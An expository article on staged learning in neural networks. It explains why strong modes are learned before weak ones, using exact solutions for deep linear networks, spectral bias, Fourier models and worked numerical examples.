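# Staged learning in neural networks: why strong modes are learned before weak ones

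## Modes, spectra and what it means to learn a direction

Staged learning is the tendency of a neural network to learn the parts of a task one after another, usually the strongest first. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Researchers can derive the order of learning on paper for very simple networks, but they have to measure it in large ones. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that the simple, solvable models consistently learn some components of a task before others. They point to similar behaviour in ordinary networks, which often learn simple functions before complex ones. Studies differ in what they count as a "component".

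### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. For a toy network with one weight w, whose ideal value is 3, it could be L(w) = ½(w − 3)². Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing its slope with respect to each weight and moving each weight a little way downhill. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. If η = 0.1 and w starts at 0, the slope is −3 and the first step moves w to 0.3. The next two steps move it to 0.57 and 0.813. The steps get smaller because the slope shrinks as w approaches 3.

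Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. In this limit, w follows a smooth curve that obeys a differential equation, here dw/dt = −(w − 3), with the solution w(t) = 3(1 − e^(−t)). Most of the exact results on staged learning concern gradient flow, because theorists can often solve its equations. Real training takes steps of finite size and usually computes each one from a small batch of the data, so a learning order derived for gradient flow still needs to be checked on real runs.

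### Directions in data, matrices and signals

Suppose a dataset consists of the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate has a variance (average squared deviation from its mean) of 2.5. The covariance of the two coordinates, which is the average product of their deviations, is 1.5. It is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariance in the other two entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Here (1, 1) has eigenvalue 4 and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 1. These two directions are the principal components of the data, and each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its direction. The first component therefore accounts for four fifths of the total variance.

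Images work the same way, with one number for each pixel and colour. In one of the image collections that *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) examines, the first principal component separates dark pictures from bright ones and explains about 24% of the variance. The second separates dark objects on a bright background from bright objects on a dark background, and the remaining components are increasingly fine patterns.

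The singular value decomposition extends the idea to any matrix, even one whose inputs and outputs are of different kinds. It splits the matrix into a sum of parts S·u·vᵀ. Each part takes the component of the input along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value S, and outputs the result along the direction u. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) sends the input (0, 1) to (3, 0) and the input (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it has two parts, with singular values 3 and 1. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the decomposition to the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain and found that the singular values fall off much faster than those of a random matrix of the same size. Artificial networks also commonly have a few strong parts and many weak ones.

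Fourier modes are waves of different frequencies. On a cycle of four positions, they are the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0), the slow wave shifted by one position, and the fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1). The signal (6, 1, 0, 1) equals twice the constant pattern plus three times the unshifted slow wave plus the fast wave. Fourier modes are the natural choice when a task looks the same after a shift, as arithmetic on a clock face does.

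Here, a mode is an independent direction or pattern, such as a principal component, a pair of singular vectors or a wave. Its strength is the corresponding eigenvalue, singular value or coefficient. A network learns a mode when the mode's strength in the network rises from near zero to a substantial share of its target. We call this rise recruitment.

### Four things called "principal modes"

Papers on staged learning use the phrase "principal modes", or something close to it, for four different objects.

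| Principal modes of … | What they are | Do the targets affect them? | Do they change in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the inputs | eigenvectors of the input covariance | no | no |
| the input–output correlation | singular vector pairs of the average product of target and input | yes | no |
| a kernel | eigenfunctions of a measure of similarity between inputs | only through training | only if the network's features change |
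| the activations | eigenvectors of the covariance of a hidden layer's outputs | only through training | yes |

For a network with output f, the relevant kernel is the neural tangent kernel, the dot product of the gradients with respect to the weights, ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′), at two inputs x and x′. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. An eigenfunction of this kernel is a pattern of outputs across all inputs that the kernel only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. As long as the kernel stays fixed and the loss is the squared error, the eigenvalue sets how fast training fits that pattern.

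The four data points above show how these meanings differ. If the target is the first number minus the second, its values are 0, 0, 2 and −2, and the average product of target and input is the vector (1, −1). The only input–output mode therefore lies along the weak direction of the data, while the direction (1, 1), which has 80% of the input variance, is useless for the task. For a plain linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the inputs, so its eigenfunctions follow the input components, and gradient flow corrects errors along (1, 1) four times as fast as errors along (1, −1). But a model that starts from zero has nothing to learn along (1, 1). A larger network that has learned the task may well have a hidden layer in which (1, −1) dominates the activations.

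Real images show the same split. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, trained classifiers on photographs from which they had removed some of the principal components. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with only the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the bottom ones, which held 20%. Image sets without backgrounds were an exception. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) reports that, across a range of visual and auditory tasks, the high-variance directions were instead the most predictive, although the low-variance ones also did remarkably well. The advantage of high-variance directions is larger still for handwriting. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, ran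 the same kind of test on six collections of handwritten lines and found that the top components were nearly as good as the full image, while a recogniser with only the bottom ones failed almost completely. They explain that a handwritten line is ink on a plain background, so the pixels vary most where the strokes are. No general rule therefore links input variance to usefulness, and knowing that a network learns "the principal components first" is not enough to tell whether it learns the useful things first.

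Variance in the activations is an equally poor guide to what a network computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network got both right on every held-out example, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. The order of learning explains part of this gap, which narrowed but did not close when the experimenters trained the hard feature first. An activation spectrum therefore depends partly on which features the network learned first.

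In language models the mismatch can be extreme. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and that removing the variation along them does not worsen its predictions. Keeping the model within 5% of its normal perplexity (a measure of prediction error) required more than 80% of the layer's dimensions. Other models differ, and in the small model Pythia-70m the high-variance directions and the useful ones roughly coincide. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the middle layers of ten language models and found between 70% and 99.9% of the variance on the first principal component. A few enormous values, which models use to steer attention, cause this concentration. In Llama-3.1-8B those values sit mainly at the first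 position of the text, and leaving that position out cuts the first component's share from 97% to 3%, so a layer's measured spectrum can depend heavily on which tokens are included.

### The shape of a spectrum

A spectrum is the list of mode strengths in descending order. Its head is the few strongest modes, and its tail is the many weak ones after them. The tail is often close to a power law, in which the eigenvalue at rank j is proportional to j^(−α). On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, and the tail exponent α is its steepness. With α = 1, the eigenvalue halves between rank 100 and rank 200, and with α = 2 it falls to a quarter. A smaller exponent means a flatter tail, with a larger share of the variance in the weakest modes.

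Few measured spectra are straight over their whole range, so the exponent depends on where one fits the line. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) run a fixed set of held-out text through a language model, compute the covariance of one layer's activations, and divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all. They then fit the slope over a window of ranks chosen in advance, which is 100 to 200 for their 12-layer models.

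Two other summaries count how many directions carry a real share of the variance. Write pⱼ for the share of mode j, that is, its eigenvalue divided by the sum. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

The participation ratio uses squares instead:

participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ² = 1 / Σ pⱼ²

Both equal 1 when a single direction carries everything, and both equal the number of dimensions when all directions carry the same amount. Take four eigenvalues that sum to 10:

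| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 (head-heavy) | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 (flat) | 4 | 4 |

The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, and the gap comes from the tail. In the head-heavy case, the three weak modes supply about 73% of the entropy but only 6% of the sum of squares. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also notes that the two measures can diverge for heavy-tailed spectra in general. Effective rank is therefore better for detecting weak modes as they appear. The participation ratio mostly reflects the strong modes. For example, Quemy's value for the final layer of GPT-2 is 1.4 out of 768 dimensions, compared with 113 out of 512 for Pythia-70m.

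Liu and colleagues compute effective rank from covariance eigenvalues, while other papers, such as *OpticalRec* (2026), use the singular values of the data matrix. For centred data, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which makes any spectrum look flatter. The head-heavy example has an effective rank of 2.56 when computed from eigenvalues and 3.58 when computed from singular values, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same convention.

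### Lazy and rich training

Whether a network's modes stay fixed during training depends on its regime. In the lazy regime, each weight moves very little, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output. The hidden features and the neural tangent kernel stay almost as they were at the start. In the rich regime, the features change, the kernel changes with them, and learning curves tend to be S-shaped. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a small network of 200 hidden units to match a "teacher" network of three. When they multiply the network's output by 0.1, the weights must grow a good deal to compensate, and they cluster around the teacher's three directions. When they multiply it by 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. Large starting weights also favour lazy training and small ones favour rich training, but *From Lazy to Rich*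 (2024) notes that an imbalance between the layers can make training lazy even when all the weights start small. The two regimes are best thought of as the ends of a scale, with practical networks probably nearer the rich end.

### Two sources of order

Modes can arrive in sequence for two quite different reasons, and Liu and colleagues give a minimal equation for each.

One possibility is that some modes have faster rates from the start. If a(t) is the amount of a mode that the network has learned and β is the target amount, then da/dt = −κ(a − β), where the rate κ is a constant that differs from mode to mode. Every mode begins to move at once, but fast ones approach their targets sooner. A fixed kernel produces these dynamics, with κ as the eigenvalue. Researchers call the pattern spectral bias when smooth waves have high rates and rapid wiggles have low ones. Because κ does not depend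 on β, a mode can be important to the task and still be learned slowly.

The other possibility is that a mode grows in proportion to its size. In a network with two layers of weights, the learned amount m of a mode can be the product of two weights, one from each layer, and each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. If the two start equal, then dm/dt = 2m(β − m), where β is the mode's target strength. A mode that starts near zero barely changes at first, then grows exponentially, then levels off at β. Early growth is faster when β is larger, so strong modes are learned first while weak ones appear not to change. In a two-layer linear network, this delay can be calculated exactly.

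A weak mode lags further behind a strong one under proportional growth than under fixed rates. With fixed rates of 4 and 1, the slow mode has reached 16% of its target when the fast mode reaches half of its own. With proportional growth, targets of 4 and 1, and a start at 0.001 for both modes, the weak mode has reached less than 1% of its target when the strong mode reaches half of its own. The mechanisms also respond differently to small initialisation, meaning starting weights close to zero. Under fixed rates, starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.001 makes no visible difference. Under proportional growth, it delays the weak mode's halfway point by a third, from 3.45 to 4.61 units of time, and widens the gap between the two modes. An experimenter who cannot see the equations can still vary the size of the starting weights and check whether the delays change.

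## The two-layer linear network, where the order can be derived exactly

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between. With two layers of weights, the input x produces the hidden activity W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. A single matrix equal to W₂W₁ would give the same outputs, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. But it changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the resulting equations for a particular family of starting weights. Their solution gives the time at which each mode appears.

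### From two matrices to separate modes

Two matrices hold everything about the training data that matters here: Σxx, the sum of xxᵀ over all examples, and Σyx, the sum of yxᵀ, where y is the target. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ

where τ is one over the learning rate. The bracket is the part of the input–output correlation that the network does not yet reproduce. Each equation multiplies it by the other layer's weights, so if both layers start at exactly zero, neither ever moves.

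We next assume that the inputs are whitened. Whitening rotates and rescales the inputs until every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated, which makes Σxx the identity matrix. The data then affect learning only through Σyx. The singular value decomposition of Σyx splits it into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength s.

For each mode, let **a** be the list of weights from its input direction to the hidden units, and **b** the list of weights from the hidden units to its output direction. The dot product **a**·**b** is the amount of the mode in the network. In these terms, the equations contain two kinds of force. One pulls **a** and **b** of the same mode together and lengthens them until their dot product equals s. The other pushes **a** of each mode away from **b** of every other mode, and this interaction makes the general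 problem hard to solve.

Saxe and colleagues removed the interaction by choosing starting weights in which each mode has its own direction among the hidden units, perpendicular to the directions of the other modes. All the dot products between different modes are then zero, and gradient flow keeps them at zero. Each mode reduces to two numbers, the lengths a and b:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

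The difference a² − b² stays constant throughout training. If a and b start equal, they therefore remain equal, and by the product rule the amount u = ab follows

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation of proportional growth, also known as the logistic equation.

### How long each mode takes

While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. Separating the variables and integrating gives the time that a mode needs to get from u₀ to a later value u₁:

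t = (τ/2s) · ln[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ]

Solving for the amount at time t gives an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

If a mode starts at a small value ε, it comes within ε of its target after a time of about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε). The learning time is inversely proportional to the mode's strength s, apart from a logarithmic factor that changes slowly.

Suppose three modes have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and all start at 0.001. They reach half of their targets at 1.04τ, 1.90τ and 3.45τ. Halving the strength slightly less than doubles the time, because the weaker mode also has a lower target. The table gives the learned share of each mode at those three times.

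| Time (in units of τ) | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 50% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 1.90 | 99.9% | 50% | 4% |
| 3.45 | 100% | 99.8% | 50% |

The loss is a poor measure of how much of the weakest mode the network has learned. Each mode's contribution to the starting loss is proportional to s², so the strongest of the three modes accounts for 76% of it and the weakest for 5%. By time 2.5 the loss has fallen by 96%, but the network has learned only 13% of the weakest mode.

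A mode takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90% of its target, whatever its starting size u₀. The wait before that grows with the logarithm of 1/u₀. A mode of strength 1 reaches 10% at time 2.4τ if it starts at 0.001, and at 5.8τ if it starts at one millionth. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) point out in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that the wait can become arbitrarily long compared with the rise as the starting weights shrink. Abrupt transitions therefore don't require nonlinear units. During the wait, the weights turn towards the strongest direction while the loss barely changes, which researchers call silent alignment.

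The solution also gives the activation spectrum. For whitened inputs with zero mean, the eigenvalues of the hidden layer's covariance are proportional to the learned amounts u. In the example, all three eigenvalues start equal, so the effective rank is 3 before training. It drops to 1.2 when the strongest mode is half-learned, rises to 1.7 when the second is half-learned, and ends at 2.6. A high effective rank can mean either that training has hardly begun or that it is nearly complete.

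### A test on a family tree

To test the formula, Saxe and colleagues simulated networks that learned the features of 32 items. Each item had its own input pattern, orthogonal to the others, and a list of 1,000 features as its target. Each feature passed from the root of a five-level binary tree down to the items, with a 10% chance of flipping along each branch, so items with a recent common ancestor shared most of their features. The networks had 32 hidden units, and the modes started at one millionth.

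The experimenters compared the predicted curves for seven modes, from the strongest to the 31st, with two simulations. One was a linear network with small random starting weights, in which the modes did interact. The other used the tanh function, which squashes the activity of each hidden unit to between −1 and 1. A tanh network has no exact modes, so they computed the correlation between its inputs and outputs and measured how much of it lay along each mode of the data. The formula was a reasonable approximation in both cases. They also measured how far the halfway times differed from the formula over 100 random starts. Both the squashing of the hidden units and the interaction between modes caused delays.

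The linear result is good evidence that the special starting weights only simplify the derivation and don't determine the order. The tanh result is weaker, and Saxe and colleagues expected it to depend on the problem. A tanh unit is almost linear while its weights are small, so the early phase should match the theory, but the later phases may not. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) similarly conclude from the theory that a two-layer tanh network with small starting weights first aligns with the strongest direction, as a linear network does, but probably does not go through the later stages in general.

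A smaller example, adapted from the 2018 paper, shows why a tree produces modes of unequal strength. The items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one feature of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. The strongest mode, with s = 2.65, contains what all four have in common. The distinction between animals and plants has s = 1.73, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have s = 1. When every mode starts at 0.001, the halfway times for these three strengths are 1.49, 2.15 and 3.45. The network learns broad distinctions first because more items and features vary together along them. Saxe and colleagues derived this pattern for tree-structured data in general. They also showed an exception in which the groups at a middle level of the tree are unusually different from one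 another. The middle-level distinction can then be the strongest, and the network learns it sooner.

The order also produces temporary errors. When the network learns whether a salmon can fly, the shared mode and the mode that separates animals from plants each eventually contribute +0.25, and the mode that separates the canary from the salmon contributes −0.5. These add up to zero, the correct answer, but the network learns the negative contribution last, so its output for "salmon, flies" climbs to about 0.38 at time 2.6 and then falls back. The modes it has learned by then are correct, and the error disappears only when it learns the weak one. A network with a single layer of weights never makes this kind of error, because all its modes grow in proportion and the three contributions always cancel.

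### What depth does

A one-layer network with weight matrix W follows τ dW/dt = Σyx − WΣxx. With whitened inputs, the amount of each mode is

b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + b₀e^(−t/τ)

In a one-layer network, the strength s determines a mode's final value but doesn't affect how long the mode takes to reach a given fraction of that value. Starting from near zero, every mode reaches half of its target at 0.69τ. The order in the two-layer network therefore comes entirely from multiplying one layer by the other.

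A one-layer network also learns in a particular order if its inputs are not whitened. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) explains that the distance between W and its final value decays as e^(−Ct), where C is the covariance of the inputs. The input variances therefore fix the decay rates, whatever the task. Whitening removes this effect and leaves only the effect of depth.

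The two effects combine in a two-layer network with unwhitened inputs. Saxe and colleagues extended their solution to the case in which the principal components of the inputs coincide with the input directions of the modes. If d is the input variance along a mode, the balanced equation becomes τ du/dt = 2u(s − du), and u ends at s/d. Early growth still depends on s, but s is now the variance multiplied by the required weight. A direction with variance 4 and a required weight of 1 has s = 4, while a direction with variance 0.5 and a required weight of 2 has s = 1. The network learns the second direction much later, even though its required weight is larger.

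For N layers of weights that all start equal, Saxe and colleagues derived

τ du/dt = N·u^(2 − 2/N)·(s − u)

With N = 1 the power of u disappears, which leaves the exponential curve, and N = 2 gives the logistic equation. With three or more layers, the relative growth rate of a small mode is about N·s·u^(1 − 2/N)/τ, which is tiny at first and rises as u grows. The mode therefore stays near zero for longer and then shoots up faster than exponentially. Integrating the early phase gives a delay of roughly

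τ·u₀^(−(N−2)/N) / ((N − 2)s)

The delay now grows as a power of 1/u₀, whereas with two layers it grows only logarithmically. The table shows the halfway times, in units of τ, for the three modes of the earlier example.

| Layers of weights | Starting amount | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 1.90 | 3.63 | 6.91 |
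| 3 | 0.001 | 2.37 | 4.66 | 9.14 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 24.9 | 49.7 | 99.1 |

Making each mode's initial value a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the learning times in a two-layer network and multiplies them by more than ten in a three-layer network. In both networks, stronger modes are still learned before weaker ones.

The shape of the loss near zero explains the difference. When all the weights are zero, the network sits at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) note in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that with two layers the surface curves downwards at this point. With L > 2 layers, the first L − 1 derivatives vanish, so the surface is much flatter and the network takes longer to leave.

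The delay need not keep growing as a network gets deeper. The exponent (N − 2)/N never exceeds 1, and although the largest stable learning rate shrinks with depth, the added layers speed up growth enough to compensate. Saxe and colleagues tested this by training linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers of units on handwritten digits from MNIST. They started every mode at 0.001 and tuned the learning rate separately for each depth. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error levelled off as depth increased. The number kept growing when they instead drew the initial weights from a Gaussian distribution, scaled so that signals keep their average size. A product of many such matrices has a few large singular values and many tiny ones, so most directions start very weak. With random orthogonal matrices, whose product has all its singular values equal to 1, training time did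 not keep growing with depth.

### Which starting weights produce the order

The logistic equation assumes that the two layers start in balance, with a = b. *From Lazy to Rich* treats the unbalanced case. Its starting weights satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, where I is the identity matrix and the number λ measures how much heavier the second layer is than the first. A common recipe for random weights, LeCun initialisation, comes close to this condition in very wide networks. For a single mode, the condition is b² − a² = λ, and since gradient flow preserves the difference, the pair of equations for a and b gives

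τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)·(s − u)

When λ = 0, this is the logistic equation. When λ is much larger than the targets, the square root is nearly constant and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate |λ|/τ, as in a one-layer network. *From Lazy to Rich* proves both limits. Between them, the order fades gradually as λ grows. For strengths 4, 2 and 1 and a starting amount of 0.001, the halfway times are 0.33, 0.48 and 0.60 with λ = 1, and 0.067, 0.069 and 0.069 with λ = 10. In a network that narrows towards the output, a much heavier second layer makes training lazy, while a much heavier first layer gives a lazy phase followed by a delayed rich one.

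For the stages to be distinct, the strengths must also be far enough apart, given the size of the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that if a two-layer network's weights start at random with typical size ε, then by the time the weights along the strongest direction have grown to order 1, those along the next direction have a size of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two modes. With ε = 0.001, that size is about 0.03 if the second mode is half as strong as the first, and about 0.5 if it is 90% as strong. Reducing it to 0.03 in the 90% case would require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁵. Modes of equal strength are learned together. In simulations with three modes, Zhang and colleagues saw the plateaus in the loss shorten as they brought the strengths closer, and when all three were equal, only the plateau at the very start remained. Adding hidden units changed little,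 provided there were enough for all the modes.

How small the starting weights must be depends on the width of the network. Jacot and colleagues gave the weights a variance of w^(−γ), where w is the number of units in each hidden layer. As w grows, the starting point lies close to a perfect solution if γ is below 1, and training is lazy. If γ is above 1, it lies close to the saddle at zero and far from any solution. They then kept the width fixed and let the starting weights shrink towards zero, without requiring balance. If the strongest mode is unique, the network first moves from zero to a solution with a single mode (rank one). They proved that this happens with certainty in networks of up to three layers and with a probability of at least one half in deeper ones. They conjecture that the network then adds one mode after another. In a numerical test that supports this, a four-layer network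 that had to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 went through three plateaus.

Staged learning can also occur when the starting weights are large. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance. The loss fell exponentially at first, then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops as the network learned the modes missing from the starting weights. When the starting weights had exactly the rank that the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no plateau, although the network still ended with the low-rank weights typical of rich training. A smooth exponential loss curve therefore doesn't prove that the features stayed fixed. The stages generally disappear when large weights are drawn independently at random. With weights of intermediate size, the plateaus are less distinct, but the network still learns the modes in approximately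 the same order.

Even small, balanced weights do not guarantee the order. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) gives a counterexample. If the modes are fully separate, each can start at a different value while the layers stay balanced, so a weak mode that starts high enough is learned first. By the logistic formula, a mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.022 reaches its halfway point at the same time as a mode of strength 2 that starts at 0.001, so the weaker mode must start 22 times higher to keep pace. Smaller starting weights make the order harder to reverse. If the stronger mode starts at one millionth, the weaker one must start about 700 times higher to keep pace.

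In simulations, Wendin and Altafini trained a linear network with five layers of weights, 11 inputs and 4 outputs. When the weights started near zero, the network typically learned the singular values one at a time, from largest to smallest, whereas from a start far from zero it learned them together and much faster. When the singular values were almost equal in pairs, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers failed to line up within each pair, although each pair stayed nearly perpendicular to the rest. Wendin and Altafini do not know whether learning is always sequential when the modes interact, which happens when the starting weights are random. The evidence for the full sequence in that case comes mostly from simulation.

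All of these derivations use gradient flow. In a simulation with six layers and five modes, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that ordinary gradient descent with finite steps learned the singular values in descending order. Computing each step from a random sample of the data kept the stages but made each mode take longer. A different update rule can change the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) proves that spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the optimiser Muon, moves all modes at the same absolute speed, so the weakest reach their targets first.

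## A one-layer Fourier model: learned head, unresolved tail and a smooth loss curve

In a two-layer linear network, weak modes are learned late because they grow in proportion to their size. Modes with fixed rates can also be learned late, and the best-known example is networks that fit waves.

### Why networks fit slow waves first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. Its hidden units were ReLUs, which output a positive input unchanged and zero otherwise. The network learned the waves in order of frequency, lowest first, even when their amplitudes rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1. In that case it learned the strongest wave last, the reverse of the order derived for two-layer linear networks. Rahaman and colleagues called this tendency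 spectral bias. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), a second group observed it at about the same time and called it the F-Principle.

The order matters when the training targets contain noise. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits. The network fitted the true labels by about the 200th step and only then began to fit the noise, so its error on clean labels fell and then rose.

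The neural tangent kernel explains the order for very wide networks, in which it stays fixed during training. Let e be the error, meaning the network's output minus the target, as a function of the input. Under gradient flow, e changes at the rate −Te, where the operator T replaces the error at each input by an average of the errors at all inputs, weighted by the kernel. Now spread the inputs evenly around a circle and describe each by its angle θ. Random starting weights favour no direction, so the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs and can be written κ(θ − θ′). Applying T to the wave e^(ikθ), with u = θ − θ′, gives

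∫ κ(u) e^(ik(θ−u)) du/2π = e^(ikθ) · ∫ κ(u) e^(−iku) du/2π = λₖ e^(ikθ)

Each Fourier wave is therefore an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λₖ, and its component of the error shrinks as e^(−λₖt). Kalvankar (2026) derives this in detail in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*.

In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated how λₖ depends on the frequency k for a two-layer ReLU network and found that it falls as 1/k² at high frequencies. A wave of frequency k should therefore take time proportional to k² to learn. To test this, they measured how long networks needed to come within 5% of waves of different frequencies. The time grew as k to a power between 1.94 and 2.15. Two of the four networks were deep, with five and ten hidden layers, so the law held somewhat beyond the two-layer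 case they had derived it for.

They also give an example with two waves. The network fitted the frequency-4 part after 50 passes through the data and the frequency-14 part after about 22,000, which is 440 times as many. The quadratic law gives a factor of about 12, so the example illustrates the order of learning well but is not evidence for the rate.

The network never learns a wave whose eigenvalue is zero. The odd frequencies from 3 upwards have zero eigenvalues if the hidden units lack bias terms, which are adjustable constants added to their inputs. Basri and colleagues trained such a network on these frequencies for 1,800 steps, and the error did not change significantly.

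Fourier waves are exact eigenfunctions only if the inputs are evenly spread. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) analyzes data on a circle, with a density that changes in steps. The eigenfunctions then oscillate faster where the data are denser, with a local frequency proportional to the square root of the density, so a network learns an oscillation of a given frequency sooner in a dense region. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias in terms of eigenfunctions in general, of which Fourier waves are one example.

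The description remains accurate for finite networks and datasets as long as the kernel is frozen. Kalvankar shows that, for low frequencies, the deviation from the ideal circle shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and of the width. The description broke down only once the kernel could change during training. In narrow networks, the changing kernel strengthened the bias toward the lowest frequencies, and the fixed rates no longer held.

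### The cyclic-shift model

Liu and colleagues use the same mathematics to study activation spectra. In their task, a model continues a sequence that moves around a cycle in equal steps. On a cycle of ten numbers with a step of 3, the sequence 2, 5, 8, 1 continues with 4. When the step and sequence length are fixed, the answer depends only on the starting position, and the same rotation of the cycle always takes that position to the answer. Rotating a Fourier wave changes its phase but not its frequency or amplitude.

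They train a linearised model with a fixed kernel that, like the one on the circle, depends only on the distance between two positions. The Fourier coefficients then evolve separately, each at its own fixed rate κᵣ. Starting from zero, the learned coefficient aᵣ of wave r approaches its target βᵣ as

aᵣ(t) = βᵣ(1 − e^(−κᵣt))

The loss is half the sum of the squared gaps, ½Σ(βᵣ − aᵣ)².

A one-layer model has no hidden layer with a spectrum to measure, so Liu and colleagues define one. They give each wave its own fixed direction in a hidden space, perpendicular to all the others, and let the coefficient aᵣ set how strongly the activity varies along it. The eigenvalues of the activation covariance are then aᵣ². The constant wave contributes nothing, because the covariance measures deviations from the mean.

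Two power laws complete the model:

βᵣ² = C·r^(−p)

κᵣ = η·r^(−q)

Here r is the rank of the mode. The exponent p describes how quickly the target energy (the squared coefficient) falls with rank, q describes how much more slowly weaker modes are learned, and η sets the overall speed. Neither law follows from the arithmetic task, since a rotation treats all waves alike. For comparison, the kernel that Basri and colleagues calculated has q = 2 if we rank the waves by frequency.

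### Head, bend and tail

With these laws, the activation spectrum at time t is

λᵣ = C·r^(−p)·(1 − e^(−x))², where x = ηt·r^(−q)

The quantity x is the time that has passed, measured in units of the time that mode r needs. For low ranks x is large, the bracket is nearly 1, and the eigenvalue is close to its final value C·r^(−p). These modes form the learned head, which has slope p on a log-log plot. For high ranks x is small and 1 − e^(−x) is nearly equal to x. The eigenvalue is then about

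C·η²t²·r^(−(p+2q))

which gives the unresolved tail, with slope p + 2q. The tail is steeper than the head because the modes in it have smaller targets and have also covered a smaller fraction of the way. The spectrum bends where x = 1, at the crossover rank

r* = (ηt)^(1/q)

At the crossover rank, a mode has reached 63% of its target. The table shows an example with p = 2, q = 1 and ηt = 100, which gives a crossover rank of 100.

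| Rank | Share of the target coefficient learned | Slope of the spectrum at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3.99 |

The bend is gradual, and even a factor of ten beyond it the slope has not quite reached its limiting value of 4.

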